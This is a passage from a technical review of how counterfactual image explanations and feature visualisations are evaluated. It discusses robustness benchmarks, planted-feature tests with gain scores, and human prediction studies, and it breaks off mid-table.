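All three methods had to turn other digits into 8s. In the two-class task the originals were 1s, and in the multiclass task they were 0s, 3s, 4s, 5s and 9s. The classifier was a small convolutional network with 99.95% accuracy on the first task and 98.16% on the second.

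To test changes to the classifier, they trained it ten more times from different random starting weights and showed the old counterfactuals to the new networks. Their *invalidation rate* is the share of counterfactuals whose predicted class changes:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\Bigl[\mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x';\theta') \neq f(x';\theta)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the new ones. The last column below is derived from the two validity columns.

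| Task | Method | Valid at first | Invalidation rate | Valid after retraining | Share of valid ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | REVISE | 100% | 19.5% | 80.5% | 20% |
| | CounteRGAN | 15% | 1.5% | 13.5% | 10% |
| | C3LT | 65% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 1% |
| Multiclass | REVISE | 100% | 4.6% | 95.4% | 5% |
| | CounteRGAN | 47% | 9.3% | 37% | 21% |
| | C3LT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The invalidation rate alone is misleading because it counts failed images as stable. In the two-class task, an image that should have become an 8 counts as stable if both networks classify it as a 1. CounteRGAN's rate was 1.5%, against 19.5% for REVISE, but 85% of CounteRGAN's images never became an 8. Of those that did, about 10% were invalidated. Sahatova and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also report validity.

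They also added faint noise to the original digits and generated new explanations. REVISE's explanations were always valid but differed a lot from its explanations for the clean digits, probably because its search took a different path through the latent space. CounteRGAN's validity in the multiclass task fell from 43% to 36% as the noise grew. C3LT's explanations changed little.

A user might well distrust a method that gives a new explanation whenever the image changes imperceptibly. But the DiME test would count the same behaviour as diversity if the two explanations show different valid reasons. Neither score accounts for what the images show, so neither distinguishes helpful variety from instability.

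C3LT's perfect multiclass results are ambiguous for another reason. A method that ignored its input and always returned the same clear 8 would also get 100% validity, no invalidation and no sensitivity to noise. Scoring closeness to the original digit would expose such a method, but Sahatova and colleagues don't do this. The benchmark also covers only one dataset and one architecture, and none of the three methods uses diffusion or flow models. It is best read as a demonstration of how to measure robustness.

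### CEL: a controlled benchmark for tables

The most thorough benchmark of counterfactual methods doesn't cover photographs. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) implements 14 methods in one software library and compiles 18 datasets, 13 for classification and five for predicting a number. All 18 are tables, such as census and credit records. The closest to images is a set of 1,797 handwritten digits, each stored as 64 numbers. The methods include well-known ones for tabular data, such as DiCE, but none of the diffusion or flow methods for photographs.

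Its design avoids several of the ACE protocol's weaknesses. Furman and colleagues rerun the methods themselves on the same five splits of each dataset rather than copying results. They also use two kinds of classifier per task instead of one. For classification, these are logistic regression and a small neural network, which is still a narrow range.

CEL measures validity, closeness, the share of fields changed, and plausibility. To measure plausibility, it fits a density model to the data of each predicted class and computes how probable the counterfactual is under that model. Unlike FID, this gives a score for each counterfactual. The score depends on the model fitting the data well, which is much easier for a table with 20 columns than for a photograph with 196,608 values. CEL's main measures don't include diversity, so it doesn't cover all four properties either.

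Furman and colleagues built the CEL library because papers use different data splits, classifiers and definitions of the measures, which makes rankings unstable. Papers on counterfactual images have the same problem, despite the common protocol. An image version of CEL would need to run MaskDiME, FiRe, CLEAR, RCSB and their predecessors from one code base and put equal effort into tuning each.

### Class synthesis and inversion

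Class synthesis and inversion don't seem to have even a protocol like ACE's. Each group picks its own classifiers, classes and scores.

MACO, DEXTER and the inverted digit networks, for example, weren't tested with the same dataset, classifier and score, so their results can't go into one table. The ACE protocol wouldn't transfer directly to these methods because its closeness measures need an original photograph, but its fixed classifiers would. A list of public networks and ImageNet classes, with an agreed number of images per class, would be enough to compare precision and diversity across methods for the first time.

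## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Nobody knows what an ordinary classifier relies on, so none of the scores described so far can show whether an explanation is true. Some researchers therefore build a classifier that relies on a feature they chose. They add a feature to the training images that is correlated with the label but otherwise unrelated to it, such as a watermark that appears mostly on smiling faces. If the classifier learns to use the watermark, a good explanation method should produce images with the watermark added or removed. FakeMNIST, with its strip of ten pixels, uses the same design. Classifiers that rely on such a cue are called Clever Hans classifiers, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

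Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the classifier learns it, so one should first test the classifier on images in which the feature and the label are unrelated. If the two classes are equally common, a classifier that uses only the planted feature labels 50% of these images correctly. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, report 51% for two planted features and 55% for a third, so those classifiers had learned little besides the planted feature.

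### Three planted features

In the 2025 paper that introduced the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), Bender and colleagues compared it with ACE, DiME and FastDiME on three datasets:

- *Square* consists of synthetic images of a small square on a plain background. The correct class depends on whether the square is bright or dark, but in the training images the brightness of the background goes along with it. The background covers more pixels and never moves, so the classifier learns to use the background.
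- The *tag test* uses CelebA faces with a copyright tag in the bottom right corner. The tag goes along with smiling.
- *Camelyon17* consists of microscope images of tissue, and the task is to recognise tumours. All the malignant training images come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so the classifier can use the hospital's staining and scanning instead of the tissue.

The classifier was a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and they repeated the tag test with a vision transformer (ViT).

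ACE, DiME and FastDiME follow the gradient of the classifier being tested. SCE first distils the classifier into a smoother copy and follows the copy's gradient, so that small local irregularities don't trap the search. It trains the copy to match the original on adversarially altered images and on blends of two images. SCE restores original pixels after every step, whereas ACE does so only at the end. SCE stops when the original classifier's decision changes.

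### Dominant rate and sparsity

The *dominant rate* compares what the counterfactuals change with what the classifier mainly uses:

$$\mathrm{DR} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

$R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the classifier follows its stronger feature when the two features indicate different classes, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the counterfactuals change the stronger feature. If the classifier follows the background in 90% of the images where the background and square indicate different classes, but only 45% of the counterfactuals mainly change the background, the dominant rate is 50%.

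A higher value isn't always better. SCE scores 103.9% on Square because it changed the background slightly more often than the classifier's behaviour warrants. In their October 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues replaced the measure with *unbiasedness*, $\exp(-\lvert \ln r \rvert)$ for a ratio $r$ of the same kind. Unbiasedness is 50% whether the ratio is half or double what it should be.

*Sparsity* measures whether an edit changes few attributes. With $\Delta$ for the change in the attributes that an encoder reads from the image,

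$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{avg}(\lvert\Delta\rvert)}{\max(\lvert\Delta\rvert)}$$

where the average leaves out the largest change. An edit that changes three attributes by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 1 − 0.1/0.8, or 87.5%. For Camelyon17 the encoder has only two attributes, tumour and hospital, so SCE's score of 58.0% there means that the smaller change averaged 42% of the larger one. Sparsity doesn't depend on which attribute changes, and an edit confined to an irrelevant attribute gets a perfect score.

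### Gain

*Gain* measures whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. The repair procedure comes from Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. In its later form it works like this:

1. Train a classifier on images with the planted feature, and measure its accuracy on test images in which the feature and the label are unrelated.
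2. Generate counterfactuals for it with the method under test.
3. Pass each counterfactual to a simulated user, a second network trained on data without the planted correlation. If this network also sees the new class, the edit changed the real feature, and the image is of no further use. If it still sees the old class, the edit changed something irrelevant, and the image joins the training set with its original label.
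4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged training set.
5. Measure its accuracy again on the same test images.

Gain is the share of errors that retraining removed:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{\mathrm{Err}_{\text{before}}}$$

In the tag test, a counterfactual of an unsmiling woman might add the tag and leave her mouth unchanged. The classifier now labels her "smiling" but the simulated user doesn't, so the procedure adds the image to the training set, which lacked unsmiling faces with a tag. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that such edits fill the rare groups, while edits to the real feature tend to add to groups that are already large, which would only increase the imbalance.

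For example, in the paper by Bender, Delzer and colleagues, repair with SCE raised the classifier's accuracy on Square from 51.1% to 94.5%. Out of 1,000 test images, the classifier got 489 wrong before the repair and 55 afterwards, so the gain is (489 − 55)/489, or 88.8%. A negative gain means that retraining made the classifier worse.

The same gain can correspond to very different improvements. When Bender and colleagues repaired the freight-car classifier with DiDAE, accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which counts as a gain of 21.6%. That classifier had been wrong on one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks, so the gain is based on very few images.

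### Results of the 2025 comparison

All figures are percentages. The non-adversarial rate is the share of flips that also flip a distilled copy of the classifier, and diversity is the attribute-based score.

| Test | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, ResNet-18 | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 72.5 | 30.9 | 69.6 |
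| | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Tag, ViT | SCE | 66.5 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 22.7 | 30.9 |
| | ACE | 59.0 | 54.6 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 0.5 | 16.0 |
| | FastDiME | 75.0 | 10.7 | 91.7 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| | DiME | 90.0 | 15.6 | 87.5 | 5.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Square | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
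| | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | 87.9 | 1.6 | −3.3 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| Camelyon17 | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 58.0 | 33.6 | 22.0 |
| | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 55.0 | 18.6 | 7.0 |
| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 55.2 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | 45.9 | 8.3 | −3.8 |

SCE has the highest gain in all four tests. Flip rate predicts gain poorly. In the tag test with ResNet-18, DiME flipped 88.5% of the images and removed 3.0% of the errors, while ACE flipped 34.0% and removed 37.8%. Most of DiME's flips didn't carry over to the copy, which suggests that they were adversarial.

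The dominant rate doesn't reliably predict gain either. FastDiME has the best dominant rate in the first test and a gain of 8.3%. With the ViT, ACE and SCE both have a dominant rate of 100%, yet SCE's gain is almost twice ACE's.

When the ViT replaces the ResNet-18, SCE's gain drops from 69.6% to 30.9%, and more than a third of its flips no longer carry over to the copy. The order of the methods stays the same, and Bender and colleagues still describe SCE's performance as fairly stable.

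They also ran the methods on two CelebA classifiers that had no planted feature, so there is no gain to report. Each cell lists the flip rate, non-adversarial rate, sparsity and diversity.

| Method | Smile | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| SCE | 81.0 / 92.6 / 76.3 / 72.9 | 91.0 / 97.8 / 79.3 / 75.5 |
| ACE | 99.0 / 98.0 / 78.9 / 19.2 | 51.0 / 80.4 / 75.8 / 46.6 |
| FastDiME | 100.0 / 78.0 / 70.7 / 38.8 | 75.0 / 52.3 / 72.2 / 39.2 |
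| DiME | 100.0 / 91.0 / 73.0 / 42.4 | 92.0 / 64.1 / 72.3 / 51.9 |

For smiles, ACE beats SCE on every measure except diversity. A smile takes up few pixels, which suits ACE. For blond hair, which takes up many, ACE changes the classifier's prediction for only half the images.

### Switching off parts of SCE

An ablation on Square removed one part of SCE at a time.

| Version | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Gain |
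|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| Without the lock | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 89.9 |
| Without the sparsity steps | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 68.7 |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 88.8 | 32.8 |
| Without the smoothed copy | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Removing the smoothed copy hurts SCE most. SCE then flips 2% of the images, about as few as ACE, so most of its advantage on Square comes from following a smoother gradient. Removing the diffusion model makes more of the edits adversarial and reduces the gain by two thirds.

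The version without sparsity steps has a dominant rate of only 25.8%, yet it still removes 68.7% of the errors. Evidently the repair can work well even when the counterfactuals rarely single out the classifier's main feature.

### Does gain escape the objections to the study?

Bender and colleagues were evaluating their own method, SCE, and one of their measures, the non-adversarial rate, favours it. SCE searches on a distilled copy of the classifier, and the non-adversarial rate tests its images on another distilled copy. The two copies probably share the classifier's broad behaviour and lack its quirks, so an edit that works on one is more likely to work on the other. SCE's perfect scores in two of the tests are therefore less impressive than they look, although its 63.9% with the ViT shows that a high score isn't guaranteed.

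This objection mostly doesn't apply to gain, because the last step in measuring gain tests accuracy on real images and involves no copy. In their October 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues argue that an edit without visible meaning can't raise the gain, since it teaches the classifier nothing. This seems right for the planted features here, because the simulated user would reject a face altered by faint noise, and the classifier would learn to ignore that noise while still relying on the tag.

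But gain still depends on the choice of test. Square has a large background partly to expose methods that prefer small edits, such as ACE. The October 2026 paper also calls Square the ideal setting for methods that edit separate regions, such as SCE.

Gain also depends on the settings. The same group has published gains on Square in four papers. The gains in the October 2025 column follow from the accuracies in the paper by Bender, Delzer and colleagues, those for January 2026 come from Bender and Morik, and those for October 2026 are averages over four runs.

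| Method | SCE paper, 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 93.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 ± 3.5 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 75.7 | 8.8 | 66.3 ± 7.4 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 ± 38.8 |

SCE comes first every time, with almost the same gain. The identical 88.8% in two columns suggests that the January paper reused the earlier result. The other methods' gains vary so much that the size of SCE's lead means very little. FastDiME made the classifier slightly worse in one paper and removed three quarters of its errors in the next. ACE's average of 38.8 with a spread of 38.8 would result if two of the four runs had removed about 78% of the errors and the other two none.

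SCE's lead over ACE on the tag test almost disappeared when Bender and colleagues repeated the test in October 2025 with 1,000 images. ACE raised accuracy from 51.4% to 79.4%, a gain of 57.6%, and SCE raised it to 79.6%, a gain of 58.0%. In the original study, the gains were 37.8% for ACE and 69.6% for SCE.

Gain is also a coarse measure, because a few good images can repair a simple classifier. In the October 2026 runs on Square, DiME flipped both the classifier and its copy on only 8.0% of the images, yet its gain was 69.1%. SCE flipped both on 92.1% of the images, and its gain was 90.6%. A person who looked at one explanation at a time would see a much larger difference between the two methods than their gains suggest.

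### Replacing the simulated user

Bender and colleagues present gain as a reproducible simulation of a human study. However, the simulated user gives the right answer because it was trained on data without the planted correlation. The 2023 paper points out that such a user works for experiments but not in practice, since anyone with that data would train the classifier on it instead.

Bender and colleagues compared several users on Square. The simulated user worked best, but a human and a program that knew which pixels mattered also improved the classifier. Random answers pushed accuracy back to chance, so the improvement came from the answers and not just from more training images.

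Faces are harder to handle than Square. In October 2026, Bender and colleagues looked at DiDAE's edits themselves and gave one answer for each edit direction, instead of letting the simulated user judge every image. On Square, the gain barely changed (80.1%, against 79.2% with the simulated user). On a blond-hair classifier, it fell from 32.7% to 20.9%. They attribute the drop to directions that mix several attributes, which makes a single answer wrong for some images.

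### Fonts and gender as planted features

In 2021, Rodríguez and colleagues tested DiVE on 100,000 small black-and-white images of letters. They generated the images with Synbols, a program that draws characters in more than a thousand fonts. They gave each of 16 characters its own group of similar-looking fonts, so a classifier could recognise a character by its font instead of its shape.

An explanation counted as successful if it changed the classifier's label but an oracle classifier still labeled it as the original character. All versions of DiVE had a higher success rate than xGEM+, an earlier method rebuilt with the same kind of autoencoder, and produced images closer to the originals. The versions that block the most influential latent directions did best. The order was the same when the autoencoder was trained on 32 characters other than the 16 in the test, which suggests that the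 generator needn't share the classifier's training data.

This score counts every disagreement between the classifier and the oracle, including one caused by an adversarial edit. It doesn't check whether the font changed, so it doesn't use the main advantage of a planted feature. Rodríguez and colleagues could have checked this with the font-recognition network they had trained when they formed the groups.

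Their second test comes closer. They trained a smile classifier on faces in which the men smile and the women don't, and counted how many counterfactuals changed the person's apparent gender. They also measured the classifier's bias by the difference between its accuracy on men and on women. Earlier work had assumed that the classifier fully learned the planted bias. Progressive Exaggeration, the third method in the table, trains a GAN for the classifier it explains.

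| Classifier and target | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, smiling | 12% | 29% | 22% | 75% |
| Biased, not smiling | 35% | 33% | 36% | 67% |
| Unbiased, smiling | 7% | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| Unbiased, not smiling | 8% | 15% | 7% | 0% |

All three methods show more gender changes for the biased classifier, so they detect the bias, but the percentages are far below the measured accuracy gap of 75 points. The two quantities aren't strictly comparable, because a 75-point gap doesn't mean that exactly 75% of the counterfactuals should change gender. Still, someone who saw that 12% of the edited faces changed gender would probably underestimate how much this classifier depends on gender.

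### Do planted features resemble natural ones?

A copyright tag always looks much the same and sits in the same corner, and hardly anything else competes with it. Natural false cues are usually weaker and overlap with the real feature. The October 2026 benchmark by Bender and colleagues includes a case in between, a blond-hair classifier that also relies on whether the person is male. The correlation exists in CelebA, and they strengthened it until it held for 98% of the training images. The gains in percent are:

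| Method | Blond hair | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| DiDAE | 35.5 ± 2.3 | 35.0 ± 10.0 |
| SCE | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiME | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| FastDiME | 13.1 ± 3.2 | 15.3 ± 3.1 |
| ACE | 7.1 | 7.4 |

Entries without a spread come from a single run. SCE removes 90.6% of the errors on Square but less than a quarter on either of the real datasets. DiDAE trails SCE on Square, with a gain of 77.0%, but leads on both real datasets. The ranking on synthetic squares is therefore a poor guide to the ranking on faces or tissue.

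In the face test, DiDAE's dictionary contained only two directions, fitted to the labels "blond hair" and "male", so it didn't have to discover the false cue. On Camelyon17, where the dictionary came from unlabelled images, DiDAE's lead is within the variation between runs.

Tests with a large dictionary are fairer, because the method has to find the planted feature among many others. In *Sparse Numbers*, each image shows a few three-digit numbers drawn from a thousand possible ones. The class depends on whether 128 is present, and 713 is the false cue. DiDAE ranked these two numbers highest, and no other entry in its dictionary scored above zero.

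For photographs, Bender and colleagues used fireboats and lifeboats. Earlier research had found that classifiers recognise fireboats partly by their water jets. A classifier trained on all the photographs was almost perfect, which left nothing to repair, so they removed the training photographs of fireboats without a jet and of lifeboats with one. DiDAE then ranked the water jet first among 6,144 directions. A linear imitation of the classifier predicted that DiDAE's edits along this direction would change the decision on the original photographs 444 times. The real classifier changed its decision 109 times, and in 92 of those cases a check confirmed that the jet had changed as intended. The repair raised accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%, a gain of 58.4%. The test is somewhat circular, because they had used the dictionary's own water-jet entry to choose which photographs to remove, so they call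 the result a check and not a discovery. They didn't run any other explanation method on this test.

The research began with a false cue that nobody had planted. The 2023 paper describes a network that sorts ovarian follicles in rats into "primordial" and "growing". The correct criterion is the number of cell layers around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Heat maps suggested that the network wasn't using the cell layers, but didn't show what it used instead. In the counterfactuals, the follicles became larger or smaller, which suggested that the network was using size.

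In the follicle dataset that Bender and colleagues later published, size agrees with the class in 82% of the 1,507 images, a much weaker correlation than in the planted tests. Repairing a classifier with SCE's counterfactuals raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 83.9%. Bender and colleagues didn't test ACE, DiME or FastDiME on the follicles, so it remains unknown whether SCE's lead holds for a false cue that arose naturally.

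## Do the images help people predict the classifier?

In the tests with planted features, a second network usually replaced the person who looks at the images. In other experiments, people predict what the classifier will do. These experiments don't need a planted feature, because running the classifier gives the right answer.

### The forced-choice test

Fel and colleagues used such a test to evaluate MACO, their method for synthesising images without a learned generator. Each trial concerns one *unit*, which here is the output for one class but can also be a neuron or channel inside the network. The participant sees four images generated for the unit, next to two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part. The participant then says which copy "the machine" favours, meaning the one that activates the unit more. Guessing is correct 50% of the time.

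Suppose the generated images show dogs with prominent eyes, and the photograph shows a dog on a lawn. The participant would predict that covering the eyes lowers the unit's activation more than covering the grass. That prediction is right if the unit responds to eyes and wrong if it responds to grass. The participant would rate the images as equally clear or realistic in both cases.

People are also poor judges of how well they have understood an image. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe features of six vision transformers and rate their own confidence. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features (3.68 out of 5), but they agreed least about what those features were and, in a separate task, were worst at locating them in new photographs.

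### Photographs as a baseline

The first forced-choice studies used InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, to test the Fourier method that Olah and co-authors published in 2017. The earliest, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), used two different photographs as the choices instead of two covered copies. Ten participants first saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They chose correctly 82% of the time when these images were synthetic and 92% of the time when they were real photographs from ImageNet. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with the ImageNet photographs.

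Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline. The photographs helped both experts and lay people more than the generated images did, including for units that Olah and co-authors had picked out as especially easy to interpret. This was true even when participants saw only one strongly activating image (73% against about 65%).

This task may favour photographs, because the choices are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. But the supposed advantage of synthetic images is that they can separate features that usually occur together, such as a lawn mower and a lawn.

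The version with covered photographs tests for this advantage. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* and tested 50 crowd workers in each of five conditions. Participants who saw no reference images got 60% right, and those who saw synthetic images got 67%. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and each group got between 66% and 67%. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others.

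Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. A fixed rule that ignores the unit, such as always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, would have scored 63%. The two first authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) extended the 2020 task to nine networks. It concluded that larger networks, more data, newer architectures and different training did not make units easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues later found a flaw in this comparison. They repeated the task for two of the networks, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which show almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored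 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer (ViT).

Participants could evidently work by elimination, because the weakly activating images show what a unit does *not* respond to. The original score was higher for the ResNet-50 (83%) than for the ViT (80%), but the ViT's score is further above its new baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23. Elimination probably inflated the 82% and 92% from 2020 as well, but it can't explain why photographs were more helpful than the synthetic images even when participants saw only one strongly activating image.

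### MACO's experiment

Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people online in September 2023 and analysed the answers of 174, after removing 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each participant was in one of four conditions: MACO images, MACO images with a mask that fades out the areas the search hardly changed, images from the Fourier method, or no images. Everyone judged 19 ImageNet classes, such as broccoli and cowboy boot, on each of three networks, two convolutional (VGG16 and ResNet50) and one ViT.

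In their pilot study, they placed the second square where it affected the unit least, as in the 2021 study. It often landed on the background, and people who had seen no generated images still chose correctly in 83% of trials. In the main experiment, they therefore placed it on another object or on another part of the same object.

The results are differences in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. The last column below converts them into percentages for an imaginary person who would score 60% without any images. The Fourier figure follows from the reported differences between the other conditions.

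| Images shown | Log-odds above no images | Score of a person who gets 60% without images |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 0.26 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO did significantly better than the Fourier method and than no images. There was no significant difference between the two versions, or between the Fourier method and no images. But this last result is weak evidence that Fourier images are useless. Their advantage over no images was 0.26, about twice the standard error of the other comparisons (0.13), which is borderline before correcting for multiple comparisons and not significant afterward. The improvement from 60% to 67% in the 2021 study corresponds to a log-odds difference of 0.30, so the two experiments may well have measured the same small benefit.

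The ViT was harder to predict than both convolutional networks, by 0.49 against ResNet50 and 0.35 against VGG16. Fel and colleagues conclude that it is harder to interpret, but they estimated this difference across all four conditions, including one where people saw no generated images. Some of the difference may come from the covered photographs, since the position of one square depended on the network. They also conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the Fourier method doesn't, but their final analysis used one average benefit per method for all three networks. A version that let the benefit vary between networks fitted the data almost equally well.

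The study had no condition with real photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge the earlier finding that photographs are more useful, and attribute it partly to the lack of realism in older synthetic images. Whether MACO's images are now as useful as photographs remains untested.

Each unit also stood for a whole class, so a participant who recognised broccoli in the images could choose the copy in which the broccoli was visible. This works whenever the other square covers a different object. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognise what MACO draws, but it is weaker evidence of which features of broccoli the network uses. As with transferability, recognisable images are informative for MACO but would reveal little about a method built on Stable Diffusion, which can draw broccoli without any classifier. For such methods, both squares should cover parts of the same object.

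### Newer tests and methods

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that offer no wrong answer to eliminate. In one, participants click where they think a feature appears in a new photograph. A heat map of the feature supplies the answer. Let $p$ be the share of the heat map's pixels with a value no higher than at the click, and $p_\mu$ the corresponding share for the map's average value. The score is

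$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so a click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, whether the feature is concentrated or spread out. In the other task, participants describe the feature in their own words.

Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median clicking score was 86 for a ViT trained on labelled images, and between 71 and 80 for four foundation models of about the same size (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP). People therefore find some networks harder to understand even when the kind of explanation is the same. Each explanation combined a MACO image with nine photographs and their heat maps, so we can't tell from this study how much the MACO image contributed.

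*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those for real reference images, instead of maximising a unit's activation. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. Matching the distributions suppresses the repeated patterns that MACO's images often contain. A user study in which people rated and described the images favoured VITAL, but nobody was asked to predict what the network would do. VITAL also has an advantage in any test of recognisability, because it copies statistics from photographs of the right class.

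### Counterfactual images against simple examples

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) compared counterfactual images with a simple baseline, ordinary images shown with the classifier's predictions, in a study with 240 participants. Participants had to identify which attributes mattered to the classifier. The researchers knew the answers because they made the images with a generator that let them bias individual attributes. Counterfactuals from an invertible neural network did about as well as the baseline overall, although they helped people identify some attributes more accurately. Concept-based explanations did worse.

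That study predates the diffusion methods that now lead the face benchmarks and produce much more realistic images. The standard protocol for evaluating those methods doesn't include a test with people, so it can't show whether more realistic images would change the result.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends having people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs and comparing their accuracy with that of people who saw no explanation. In a suitable test of counterfactual images, one group would study edited portraits, another would study ordinary portraits with the classifier's labels, and a third would see nothing. All three would then predict the labels of new portraits. The test should use a difficult classifier, because *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that heat maps helped people find biases in simple cases but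 were ineffective in complex ones.

### Human ratings and automatic measures

Using automatic scores to predict what people think of an explanation would be much cheaper than asking them. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, published in March 2026, tested whether this works on tables of data about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals for perceived accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Each counterfactual got about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into one quality score.

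They compared this score with seven automatic measures, including the number of fields changed, the distance from the original and an oracle score. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with quality (0.31). The trust score measures how much closer a counterfactual lies to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

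| Data | Counterfactuals | Correlations with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | −0.38 to −0.64 for several measures, including fields changed and distance |
| Obesity | 30 | 0.37 to 0.52 for diversity, trust score and completeness |
| Heart disease | 25 | none significant |

Combining the measures hardly helped. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of prediction model, and the best kind, random forests, still did worse on average than always guessing the mean rating.

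The direction of these correlations is uncertain because participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. The researchers interpret the mushroom results as a preference for fewer changes, which is correct only if higher numbers mean better ratings. The main finding doesn't depend on the direction, because the correlations are weak overall and inconsistent between datasets. However, with 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Individual raters also agreed little with each other, which limits how strongly any measure could correlate with their ratings.

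Human ratings predict each other much better. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed the CounterEval dataset, in which 206 people rated 30 scenarios on eight scales. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility, meaning whether someone could act on the suggested change, and trust that the change would work. The other ratings alone explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. Part of this may be because the same person gave all eight ratings and liked or disliked a scenario as a whole.

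CounterEval's scenarios also come from tables, such as census and diabetes records, and neither study transfers directly to photographs. A person refused a loan may want to know what they could feasibly change, but feasibility doesn't matter when an image of a cougar is altered to look like a cheetah. Counting changed fields has no direct equivalent in pixels, and neither study includes FID, LPIPS or COUT. The studies still show why a plausible automatic measure needs to be checked against people's judgments before it can replace them.

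Ratings don't always reflect understanding, either. Domnich and colleagues cite one study in which counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust without significantly improving people's predictions, and another in which counterfactuals improved understanding without reliably raising confidence or trust. So an automatic measure could disagree with ratings and still identify the explanations people learn most from.

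### GPT-4o as a substitute judge

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* used GPT-4o instead of human raters and averaged its ratings for validity, sparsity, proximity and realism into one score out of 10. The paper's own method came first on seven of eight tasks. The table gives the flip rate and then GPT-4o's score for three of those tasks.

| Task | DiME | ACE | The paper's method |
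|---|---|---|---|
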